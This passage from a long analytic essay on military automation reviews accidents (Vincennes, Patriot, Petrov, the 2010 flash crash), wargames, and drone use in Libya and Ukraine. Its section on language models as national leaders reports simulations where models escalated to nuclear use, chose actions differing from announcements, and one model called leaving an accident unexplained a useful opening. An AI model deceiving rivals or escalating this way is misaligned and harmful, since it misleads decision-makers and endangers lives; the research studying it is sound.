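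*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, gives two possible explanations for why the crew thought the airliner was descending. Aegis, which assigned each aircraft a track number, may have automatically given the airliner a new number and matched its old one, 4474, to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have been told that it was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft. Alternatively, the crew may have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance for a falling altitude. The display didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

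The official inquiry instead emphasised stress and "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of trained people to overlook evidence that doesn't match the attack they expect. Both explanations could be true, since a confusing display makes it easier for people to see what they expect. The inquiry's 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral William Crowe, then America's most senior officer, told reporters that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. So during a battle, the captain needed a reason not to fire. He would probably have waited if he had seen the same radar picture on a quiet day.

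### A false alarm and a market crash

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then reported four more. Scharre's book *Army of None* explains that the moment was very dangerous because the Soviet military, which had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier, was on alert for retaliation.

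The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He had only a few minutes, because a missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour and Soviet leaders would need time to respond. He reported a false alarm. He later said he had thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he had not trusted the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

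The common claim that Petrov saved the world is hard to establish. Much of the story rests on what he remembered years later. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles. The case still shows that a person with a few minutes and some knowledge of the enemy can correctly reject a machine's warning.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened without a faulty sensor. Two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, concluded in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that it began when a trader decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. According to WatersTechnology's summary of the findings, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Financial Planning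 reports that a person had picked the algorithm from a menu.

High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. That raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If 50,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would sell 4,500 in the next. If other programs then traded contracts among themselves until the volume reached 100,000, it would sell 9,000, although there were no more real buyers than before.

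The algorithm took about 20 minutes to sell everything, which was long enough for someone to stop it, but the steepest part of the fall took less than five minutes. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, and some shares sold for pennies. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover, and the Dow closed down 348 points.

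### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these *normal accidents* because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A tax office may be complex, but it works slowly enough for someone to catch most mistakes, while a row of dominoes is tightly coupled but easy to understand.

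Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells:

1. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light.
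3. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open, and its indicator light also failed.

All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. Their software may contain millions of lines of code, so nobody can test it in every situation that might arise. When weapons react faster than people can, there is little time to recover from a mistake. An enemy makes both problems worse by looking for weaknesses and exploiting them, for example with false signals. And when two sides' weapons react to each other, they form one tightly coupled system that nobody designed.

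The theory is better at explaining accidents than at predicting how often they will happen. An accident is "inevitable" in the long run whether the average rate is one in ten years or one in 10,000, but a navy could reasonably accept the second risk and not the first. Scharre acknowledges that engineers often cannot estimate the rate in advance.

Other researchers think good organisations can prevent most of these accidents. They point to nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, where experienced crews operate dangerous technology and look for small errors. Hawley accepts that such organisations exist but says Patriot units were never among them. Their crews had too little training and moved to other jobs before they became experts.

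*Machine Failing* criticises both theories for concentrating on what happens after a weapon enters service. It opens with a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the battery's software had grown because the computer had run for a long time without a restart. Engineers knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to leave the system running for so long. They could have learned that soldiers did so by talking to the crews.

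The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory fairly well, because a false radar track and a misunderstood order combined in a way that commanders had not foreseen. The Tornado shootdown fits it less well, since its causes included overly broad criteria and known problems with identification equipment. Better design and testing could prevent accidents like the Tornado's, but would help less with accidents that depend on how a rival's weapons behave.

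### How much damage before someone steps in

Scharre contributes the idea of *damage potential*, the damage a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how powerful the weapon is, where it operates, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how soon someone can intervene.

He compares radar-hunting weapons that all have the same faulty target recognition. The American HARM missile flies for only about four and a half minutes, towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it is unlikely to come across a wrong target. The Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours and is more likely to find one, but it can only crash into one target. An autonomous aircraft with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. If a person had to approve each attack, they could stop after the first mistake.

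For example, suppose such an aircraft carries eight missiles and fires one every 20 seconds. If a supervisor takes a minute to notice the problem and stop the aircraft, it fires about three missiles. If nobody can contact it, it fires all eight. Ten aircraft with the same fault and no radio link could fire 80.

Scharre concludes that an autonomous weapon could do more damage than a comparable semi-autonomous one, even if it makes mistakes less often. The Patriot record supports this only in part. People failed to prevent either shootdown, and the precaution they took after the first contributed to the second. Human control did stop the series of accidents, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission. The batteries launched no more missiles in that war. But commanders can ground either kind of weapon between missions, so human control has the greatest advantage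 over autonomy when a weapon can attack many times in one mission.

### Errors that happen all at once

Machines of the same type usually run the same software, so they may all fail in the same way. Scharre mentions eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. He argues that people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

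Suppose, for example, that 500 operators each control one weapon, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking a wrong target during an operation. An army replaces the operators with 500 identical machines. In one operation in 1,000, an unusual condition triggers a shared fault and every machine attacks a wrong target, while in the other 999 none does.

| In one operation | 500 independent operators | 500 machines with a shared fault |
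|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than 15 errors | Less than 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 500 errors | Effectively zero | 0.1% |

If each error kills one civilian, the operators would kill about 5,000 civilians in 1,000 operations, and the machines would kill about 500. Someone concerned only with the number of civilian deaths should prefer the machines.

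Someone concerned with escalation may worry more about 500 simultaneous attacks than five scattered mistakes, because a rival government might accept an apology for the mistakes, but the attacks would look like the start of a war. Over 1,000 operations, the chance of at least one such mass failure is about 63 percent if engineers don't find the fault first.

The machines could still be the safer choice, depending on how governments react to single mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that one mistaken attack starts a war. With five mistakes on average, the operators' risk of war in each operation is about 5*q* when *q* is small. If a mass failure always starts a war, the machines' risk is 0.001. The machines are therefore more dangerous only if *q* is below 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. No war is known to have started by accident, which suggests that *q* is low, but there have been too few comparable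 incidents to show that it is below 1 in 5,000.

The example also exaggerates how independent people are. Operators with the same training who see the same software output may make the same mistake. Suppose a shared fault makes 500 semi-autonomous weapons each propose a wrong target. If operators reject 90 percent of these targets, there will still be about 50 wrong attacks, and if the army has taught operators to trust the system, there may be several hundred.

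The army could also make its machines less alike. If it divided its 500 machines equally among five software versions with independent faults, each with the same 0.1 percent chance of failing, the average would still be 0.5 errors. The chance of at least one failure would rise to about 0.5 percent, but a failure would usually affect only 100 machines.

### How far the comparisons hold

The Tornado case is a serious problem for the idea that human approval is enough. A person decided to fire, so the attack was semi-autonomous under the usual definitions. But the Patriot crew had only a minute, poor communications and training that discouraged doubt. Petrov had a little longer and a reason, independent of the satellites, to doubt their warning. Even more time and accurate data are not always enough, because the *Vincennes* crew had both, with about four times as long as the Patriot crew, and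 still shot down an airliner. Three cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most, so experiments on automation bias are useful.

The comparison with financial markets is weaker because battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading, as Scharre also notes in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). The sinking of a ship also cannot be reversed, unlike many of the most absurd trades of the 2010 crash, which exchanges later cancelled.

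The 2003 Patriot accidents also had something like a circuit breaker, because the batteries and the aircraft belonged to the same coalition and the Air Force could order the batteries to stop firing. When the F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery, both sides could soon find out from their own commanders what had happened. An accident between two rival navies could be harder to contain, because they would have no shared commander and each would have reason to doubt the other's explanation.

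All four cases are also famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they cannot show how often automated systems fail. Events in which a warning system worked properly, or software correctly identified an airliner that a tired crew would have shot down, get little attention. The same bias affects judgements about people. Petrov became well known because he was right to doubt a machine, while an officer who wrongly ignored a good warning in an exercise would probably remain unknown. Some failures may also be missing from the record because governments keep them secret.

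The Patriot campaign is unusual because there is a rough count of the sorties in which nothing went wrong. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. That rate comes from one system in one short war, and the aircrews were trying to be recognised as friendly. In a crisis between rivals, some aircraft would be hostile, and others might deliberately behave as if they were.

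## Wargames, simulations and experiments

Researchers can give several groups the same invented crisis, change one detail between groups, such as whether a lost aircraft had a crew, and compare what the groups decide. They cannot do this with a real event, for example by fighting the *Vincennes* battle again with a better display to see whether the airliner survives. Players in an invented crisis know that nobody will die if they choose badly, so their choices are weaker evidence than real decisions, but it is easier to tell what caused them.

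### Machine speed and autonomy settings

In 2020 the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. It describes a wargame in which players commanded autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation.

Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. A player might let his boats fire without approval to show that he would not back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the car. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) reports that survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible. But if the rival cannot tell which setting a boat is on, letting it fire without approval raises the risk of an unwanted battle without signaling resolve.

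The finding about speed directly concerns the theory that fast machines cause escalation, but it comes from a single game, and RAND calls its report exploratory. One game can show that something might happen, but not how often. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same game many times with both fast and slow systems. They would also have to decide how the machines behave, and a designer who expects machines to overreact may write rules that make them do so.

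The think tank CSIS complained that nobody had tested claims about AI and escalation beyond literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games of this kind. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised experiment it ran in early 2023 with 29 players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led the fictional Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had adopted AI in its armed forces and government, while the other was told that this was unknown. Each player then picked three responses from a list of 24.

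In the first round, the two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and no player relied on military options alone. CSIS concludes that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The sample is too small for such a broad conclusion. If 5 of 15 players in one group had chosen a show of force, compared with 9 of 14 in the other, the second group's rate would be nearly twice the first's, but the difference would still not be significant on a standard statistical test. The experiment also tested what players knew about a rival's AI, not what happens when autonomous weapons face each other. CSIS scripted Purple's moves in advance, so Purple had no algorithm that could react to Green's.

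In discussion, some players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. Players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI put more effort into diplomacy. But CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once fighting has begun. Its results are compatible with RAND's, because the first round of its game gave players time to talk before anyone had fired.

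Armies may want full autonomy even if it makes crises more dangerous. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to pit a company of American troops against Russian forces, with enemy countermeasures such as jamming. Remote-controlled vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with both autonomous and crewed ones, and the enemy could easily exploit them. This weakens one reply to Arkin, that a remote-controlled robot would protect soldiers just as well as an autonomous one. An army has a strong reason to prefer autonomous robots if an enemy can cut the link to a remote operator.

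Players also sent robotic vehicles ahead to scout, often explicitly as bait. This may save soldiers' lives in a war, but in a crisis it would give the other side more chances to start shooting.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether governments tolerate losing machines more easily than losing people. He divided 28 players with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

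All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an officer on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions or a show of force.

Seven games is a very small sample, but all three crewed-aircraft teams recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the crewed-aircraft teams is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent.

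The players gave mostly practical reasons, talking more about preventing further attacks and avoiding looking weak than about revenge. Only the drone teams joked about their loss, but they still thought that doing nothing would invite more attacks. One of these teams wanted fighter jets to escort future drones, which would put pilots back in danger.

The two versions of the game differed both in whether the aircraft had people on board and in whether anyone died. To separate these effects, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers and varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to that of an uncrewed one, even when the pilot survived.

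This is fairly good evidence that American officers respond more mildly to losing a drone. But the drones in the experiment were remote-controlled, and they were the targets of the attack. The same results suggest that a government would respond strongly if an autonomous boat sank one of its crewed ships.

Another wargame by Lin-Greenberg showed that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. This fits RAND's suggestion that crewed forces may be better at deterring an enemy. These games are too small to show whether more frequent incidents would outweigh the milder responses. Lin-Greenberg thinks milder responses still help to control escalation, but accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger one.

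In a 2024 game closer to the accident that critics fear, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. In the scenario, the American president has ordered a new autonomous weapon to fire automatically, and it misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, but not whether a machine or a person had made the mistake, so the game cannot show whether autonomy makes such an accident harder to contain. It showed that the language models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers were strongly affected by changes in the scenario.

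### Language models as national leaders

Most recent experiments on AI and escalation use language models as national leaders or their advisers, and do not test autonomous weapons. The targeting software on a patrol boat might compare a radar signal with a list of known warships, but it would not assess how a retreat might affect its country's reputation. The results are therefore more relevant to decision-support systems, and would apply to weapons only if armed forces let language models control them.

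In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated states, without human oversight. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one whose developers had not trained it on human ratings of its answers. That training may have restrained the others, but with only one such model to compare, other differences between the models could explain the result. The models are also several generations old.

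Payne, of King's College London, used newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two players led opposing fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

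At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which a model's chosen action was occasionally replaced with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident was informed of it, so the action looked deliberate to its rival. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. A small risk per action can add up to this figure, since in a 16-turn game with two players, a 6 percent chance of an accident per action gives an 86 percent chance of at least one.

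The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, once a final nuclear warning and once a wider nuclear campaign, and an accident raised it to all-out war. An accident is more dangerous when a crisis has already escalated this far, because fewer steps remain before all-out war.

The games also illustrate why a side might not want to explain an accident. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably" and described this as a useful opening. A human leader might likewise see an advantage in leaving an accident unexplained, and a hotline would help only if the side that made the mistake wanted to admit it.

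GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000.

A deadline fixed the turn on which the game would end but did not give the model less time to decide. The result therefore concerns the temptation to gamble before a certain defeat. It is not evidence that time pressure makes AI dangerous, and it does not address the fear that two swarms will react within half a second. Payne also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

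Games between copies of the same model varied just as widely. The war between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 ended in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Having the same software on both sides therefore does not guarantee calm or disaster. The two games used different scenarios, which may explain part of the contrast.

### Disagreement about why models escalate

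In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' training text, which they argue contains much about deterrence, coercion and the logic of nuclear war but relatively little about how to calm a crisis.

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of the games causes AI models to escalate. Their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a simulated border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

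This is a plausible explanation for some of Payne's results. One of his scenarios included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which is close to an instruction to take risks. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models could also propose any move, while Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

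Other simulations have produced less extreme results. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes games in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that researchers have found that rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changes models' decisions. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English.

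Running a simulation thousands of times would average out random variation but not a bias built into the model. In League and Dawson's own Napoleonic wargames, for example, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation, and more runs would only have produced the same result.

These experiments therefore cannot show that AI in general prefers war, but they give governments a reason to be careful about using language models as crisis advisers. If a president received different advice because an aide had rephrased the question, that would be a problem whether the cause was the training text, the instructions or chance.

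### How much a human approver adds

Many proposals would keep a person in the decision, but this helps only if that person is willing and able to reject what the software recommends. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reviews research on human-machine interaction, which suggests that people who merely monitor an automated system can lose track of what is happening and find it harder to intervene. If Horowitz is right that experience reduces automation bias, a rule requiring human approval would protect civilians better in an army whose officers know the system's faults than in one that has just bought the system.

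Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A careful officer rejects 15 of the wrong ones, leaving five mistaken attacks, while a trusting officer rejects only one, leaving 19. If neither rejects any correct targets, their approval rates are similar, at 98.5% and 99.9%, and both have obeyed a rule that requires human approval.

An army could learn more by planting false targets in an exercise. An officer who normally notices half of them would have about a 1 percent chance of catching nine or more out of ten. These tests would be especially useful when the software is good, because an officer who almost never sees a real mistake gets little practice at finding them.

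That exercise would test whether officers can recognise an unlawful target. A test of crisis stability would have to include targets that are lawful but unwise to attack, such as an enemy warship that has started to turn away while the two governments are negotiating.

### Public attitudes

Surveys measure people's opinions of military AI, not how they would act in a crisis. For a study by Jungherr and colleagues, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States in January 2026. The survey covered six military uses of AI, one lethal and one non-lethal at each of three levels of automation: only supporting human decisions, acting with a person involved, and acting entirely by itself.

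Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. People who morally objected to machines making life-and-death decisions mainly opposed fully autonomous lethal force and were not generally against military AI.

The best predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. A person who thinks AI is dangerous may be especially reluctant to let only the enemy have it. If governments reason in the same way, warnings about autonomous weapons could encourage an arms race as well as a treaty. The findings are correlations and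 do not show what caused people's opinions.

Campaigners who invoke the Martens Clause can use the survey as evidence about the public conscience, although ranking as the least popular of six uses does not mean that a majority in every country opposes autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues also cite work by Horowitz and Maxey showing that some people object to these weapons on principle, while others object because they doubt the weapons would work well. Those who doubt the weapons might change their minds if the weapons performed well.

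Public opinion affects whether a weapon or a treaty seems legitimate, and so whether a government can keep supporting it. But whether a weapon is popular or unpopular does not show whether it complies with the laws of war. Nor does it show whether the weapon is destabilising, since most respondents cannot know how two navies' software would interact. The six questions varied only how lethal and how automated the technology was, so a patrol boat that might start a war would fall into the same category as a munition that hunts people in a besieged city.

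### Testing legal judgement and escalation together

Most of these experiments provide evidence about crisis stability rather than the laws of war, and most do so indirectly. RAND, CSIS, Lin-Greenberg and Payne did not score whether attacks complied with the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions.

In Lin-Greenberg's games, players on one drone team noted that entering Katunian territory to deal with the wreckage would violate international law. Two of the teams that had lost a crew recommended sending troops in anyway to recover the bodies. But Lin-Greenberg did not set out to measure legal judgement, and the legal problem mainly concerned sovereignty rather than how the troops would fight.

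An experiment could test how autonomy affects both compliance with the laws of war and crisis stability. Teams might command patrol boats in a strait that ferries also use. Half the teams would give their boats full autonomy, and half would approve each shot. Military lawyers who did not know which boats were autonomous would judge whether each attack was lawful, and the researchers would record whether the crisis became a war. The results could show whether autonomy reduced unlawful attacks while making war more likely, or the reverse.

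The main obstacle is the number of players needed. If autonomy raised the share of games ending in war from 5 percent to 15 percent, researchers would need about 140 games in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. With one team of four per game, that means more than 1,100 people, compared with Lin-Greenberg's 28. Language models could play that many games in hours, which is one reason League and Dawson want to use them. Both agree with Panda and Reddie, however, that games played only by models are much better evidence about the models than about how people would fight a war.

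## Autonomous and uncrewed weapons in recent conflicts

Armies have used drones in wars and crises for years, so that record should be a better guide than war games. In a joint statement before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warned of growing reports that armies were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons, but they named no incident.

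Individual autonomous attacks are hard to confirm because autonomy is largely a matter of software. A drone that picks its own target can look exactly like one that a pilot steers, and witnesses can't tell their strikes apart. To find out whether the drone or a person selected the target, an investigator needs the drone's software, a record of its radio link, or honest testimony from the people who launched it.

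### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported case comes from Libya's civil war. In 2020 the UN-backed government, with Turkish help, drove commander Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

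Newspapers then suggested that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. But the panel never directly said that an autonomous drone had killed anyone, as an article in The Verge pointed out. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study on the Red Cross's website, reprints that article along with the panel's passage. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) reads the report the same way. The panel described drones that could attack without a radio link, but it did not say that the link was off in any particular attack. Its one mention of "significant casualties" seems to refer to Haftar's air-defence units, which faced several kinds of drone. The government's forces were also firing howitzers and rockets, so it would have been hard to tell which weapon had killed whom.

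Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to choose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could work this way but said nobody necessarily knew that it had. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, had advertised software that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that STM denied after the UN report that the drone could strike autonomously. A company has reason to exaggerate a weapon's abilities in a brochure and play them down after a UN report, so neither statement settles what the drone could do.

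It is therefore unknown whether a person or a Kargu-2 selected the targets. This matters legally because retreating soldiers are lawful targets but surrendering soldiers are not, and the two may be hard to tell apart on camera. Kallenborn also contrasted the Kargu-2 with weapons that home in on radar, such as the Harpy. A child does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake a child for a soldier. The panel reported no evidence that this happened in Libya.

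### Finishing an attack when the link fails

Much more is known about the drones that Russia and Ukraine use every day. Both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remote-controlled drones lose contact before reaching their targets. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual solution, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy. A pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then steers the drone for the last few seconds, following the target even if jamming cuts the link.

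A drone that uses AI guidance to hit a target selected by a person is a semi-autonomous weapon, much like a fire-and-forget missile. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology.

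The economic incentive is strong. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module, starting at $150, that it claims raises hit rates two to five times. If a $1,000 drone hits its target 20 percent of the time, each hit costs $5,000 on average. If the module adds $150 and doubles the hit rate to 40 percent, the cost per hit falls to $2,875. Independent hit rates would make this calculation more reliable, since the company has a commercial interest in its claim.

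Last-mile autonomy raises a fairly small legal problem. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres. If the link is down and a family steps out of a house beside the target in that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack. But the pilot has just seen the target and its surroundings, so the attack is much easier to defend legally than one that follows an hour-long autonomous search over farmland.

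An army that already uses last-mile autonomy could change the software so that the same drones find their own targets, and outsiders would see no difference. The change would benefit the army because a drone that needs no pilot has no link for the enemy to jam and does not reveal its operator's location. Drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine.

### The "Terminator" test

Ukraine seems to have tested fully autonomous drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in "Terminator mode". The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*).

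On this account, the software selected the victims within an area that people had chosen, which would make the drones autonomous weapons under any common definition. Their compliance with the rule of distinction would then have depended almost entirely on whether the area was free of civilians. Some residents were still living in Chasiv Yar in 2024, though the drones may have flown over trenches well outside the town.

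The evidence is thin. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian news report on the interview, there was no recording, Kokhanovskyy had not been present and the defence ministry did not answer questions. Kokhanovskyy also said Ukraine had only tested the system and never adopted it widely. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, but this can show that soldiers are dead without showing which weapon killed them or whether any of them had tried to surrender. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) sensibly treats the story as unconfirmed.

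### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

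In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a *New York Times* investigation, Kramer (2026) reports how Ukrainian officials concluded that AI had guided the drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have been steering them. They also carried a small, commercially available Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that listed its targets. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank.

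This evidence is far better than the evidence for Libya, but most of it comes from one side in the war. *Times* reporters saw debris from two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product. The account of the computer's software, though, comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Kateryna Bondar, of CSIS in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. If Russia encrypts its next drones, investigators may learn much less from the wreckage.

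Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as occurring without a human in the loop. This is true only of the final choice of target, a propane tank, because people had already chosen the petrol station. The drone is still better described as autonomous, since nobody had selected that tank and the drone might have found a different one, or something that merely looked like one. A lawyer could argue that it was semi-autonomous because a person had selected a specific site and the software had only picked a part of it.

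It is harder to say that autonomy caused the deaths. The drone crashed into a wall on its way to something else; its software did not misidentify Bubynets as a soldier. A piloted drone or an ordinary rocket could also have hit the wall. A pilot might have seen the people and turned away, but might also have lost the link and crashed in the same place.

The choice of target may also have been unlawful. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and attacking one is unlawful unless it has become a military objective, for example by supplying an army. Local officials said that Russia had been trying out these drones on pumps and propane tanks as well as on military recruitment centres. If the station was civilian, the people who sent the drone there chose an unlawful target, and more accurate software would only have made the drone more likely to destroy it. In that case a court could try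 whoever chose the station, so there would be no accountability gap.

The Zaporizhzhia attack shows how far some uses of autonomous weapons have moved from earlier practice, because the drone flew into a city and nobody could stop it. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the Red Cross said armies mostly used such weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision.

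### Lavender and the twenty-second check

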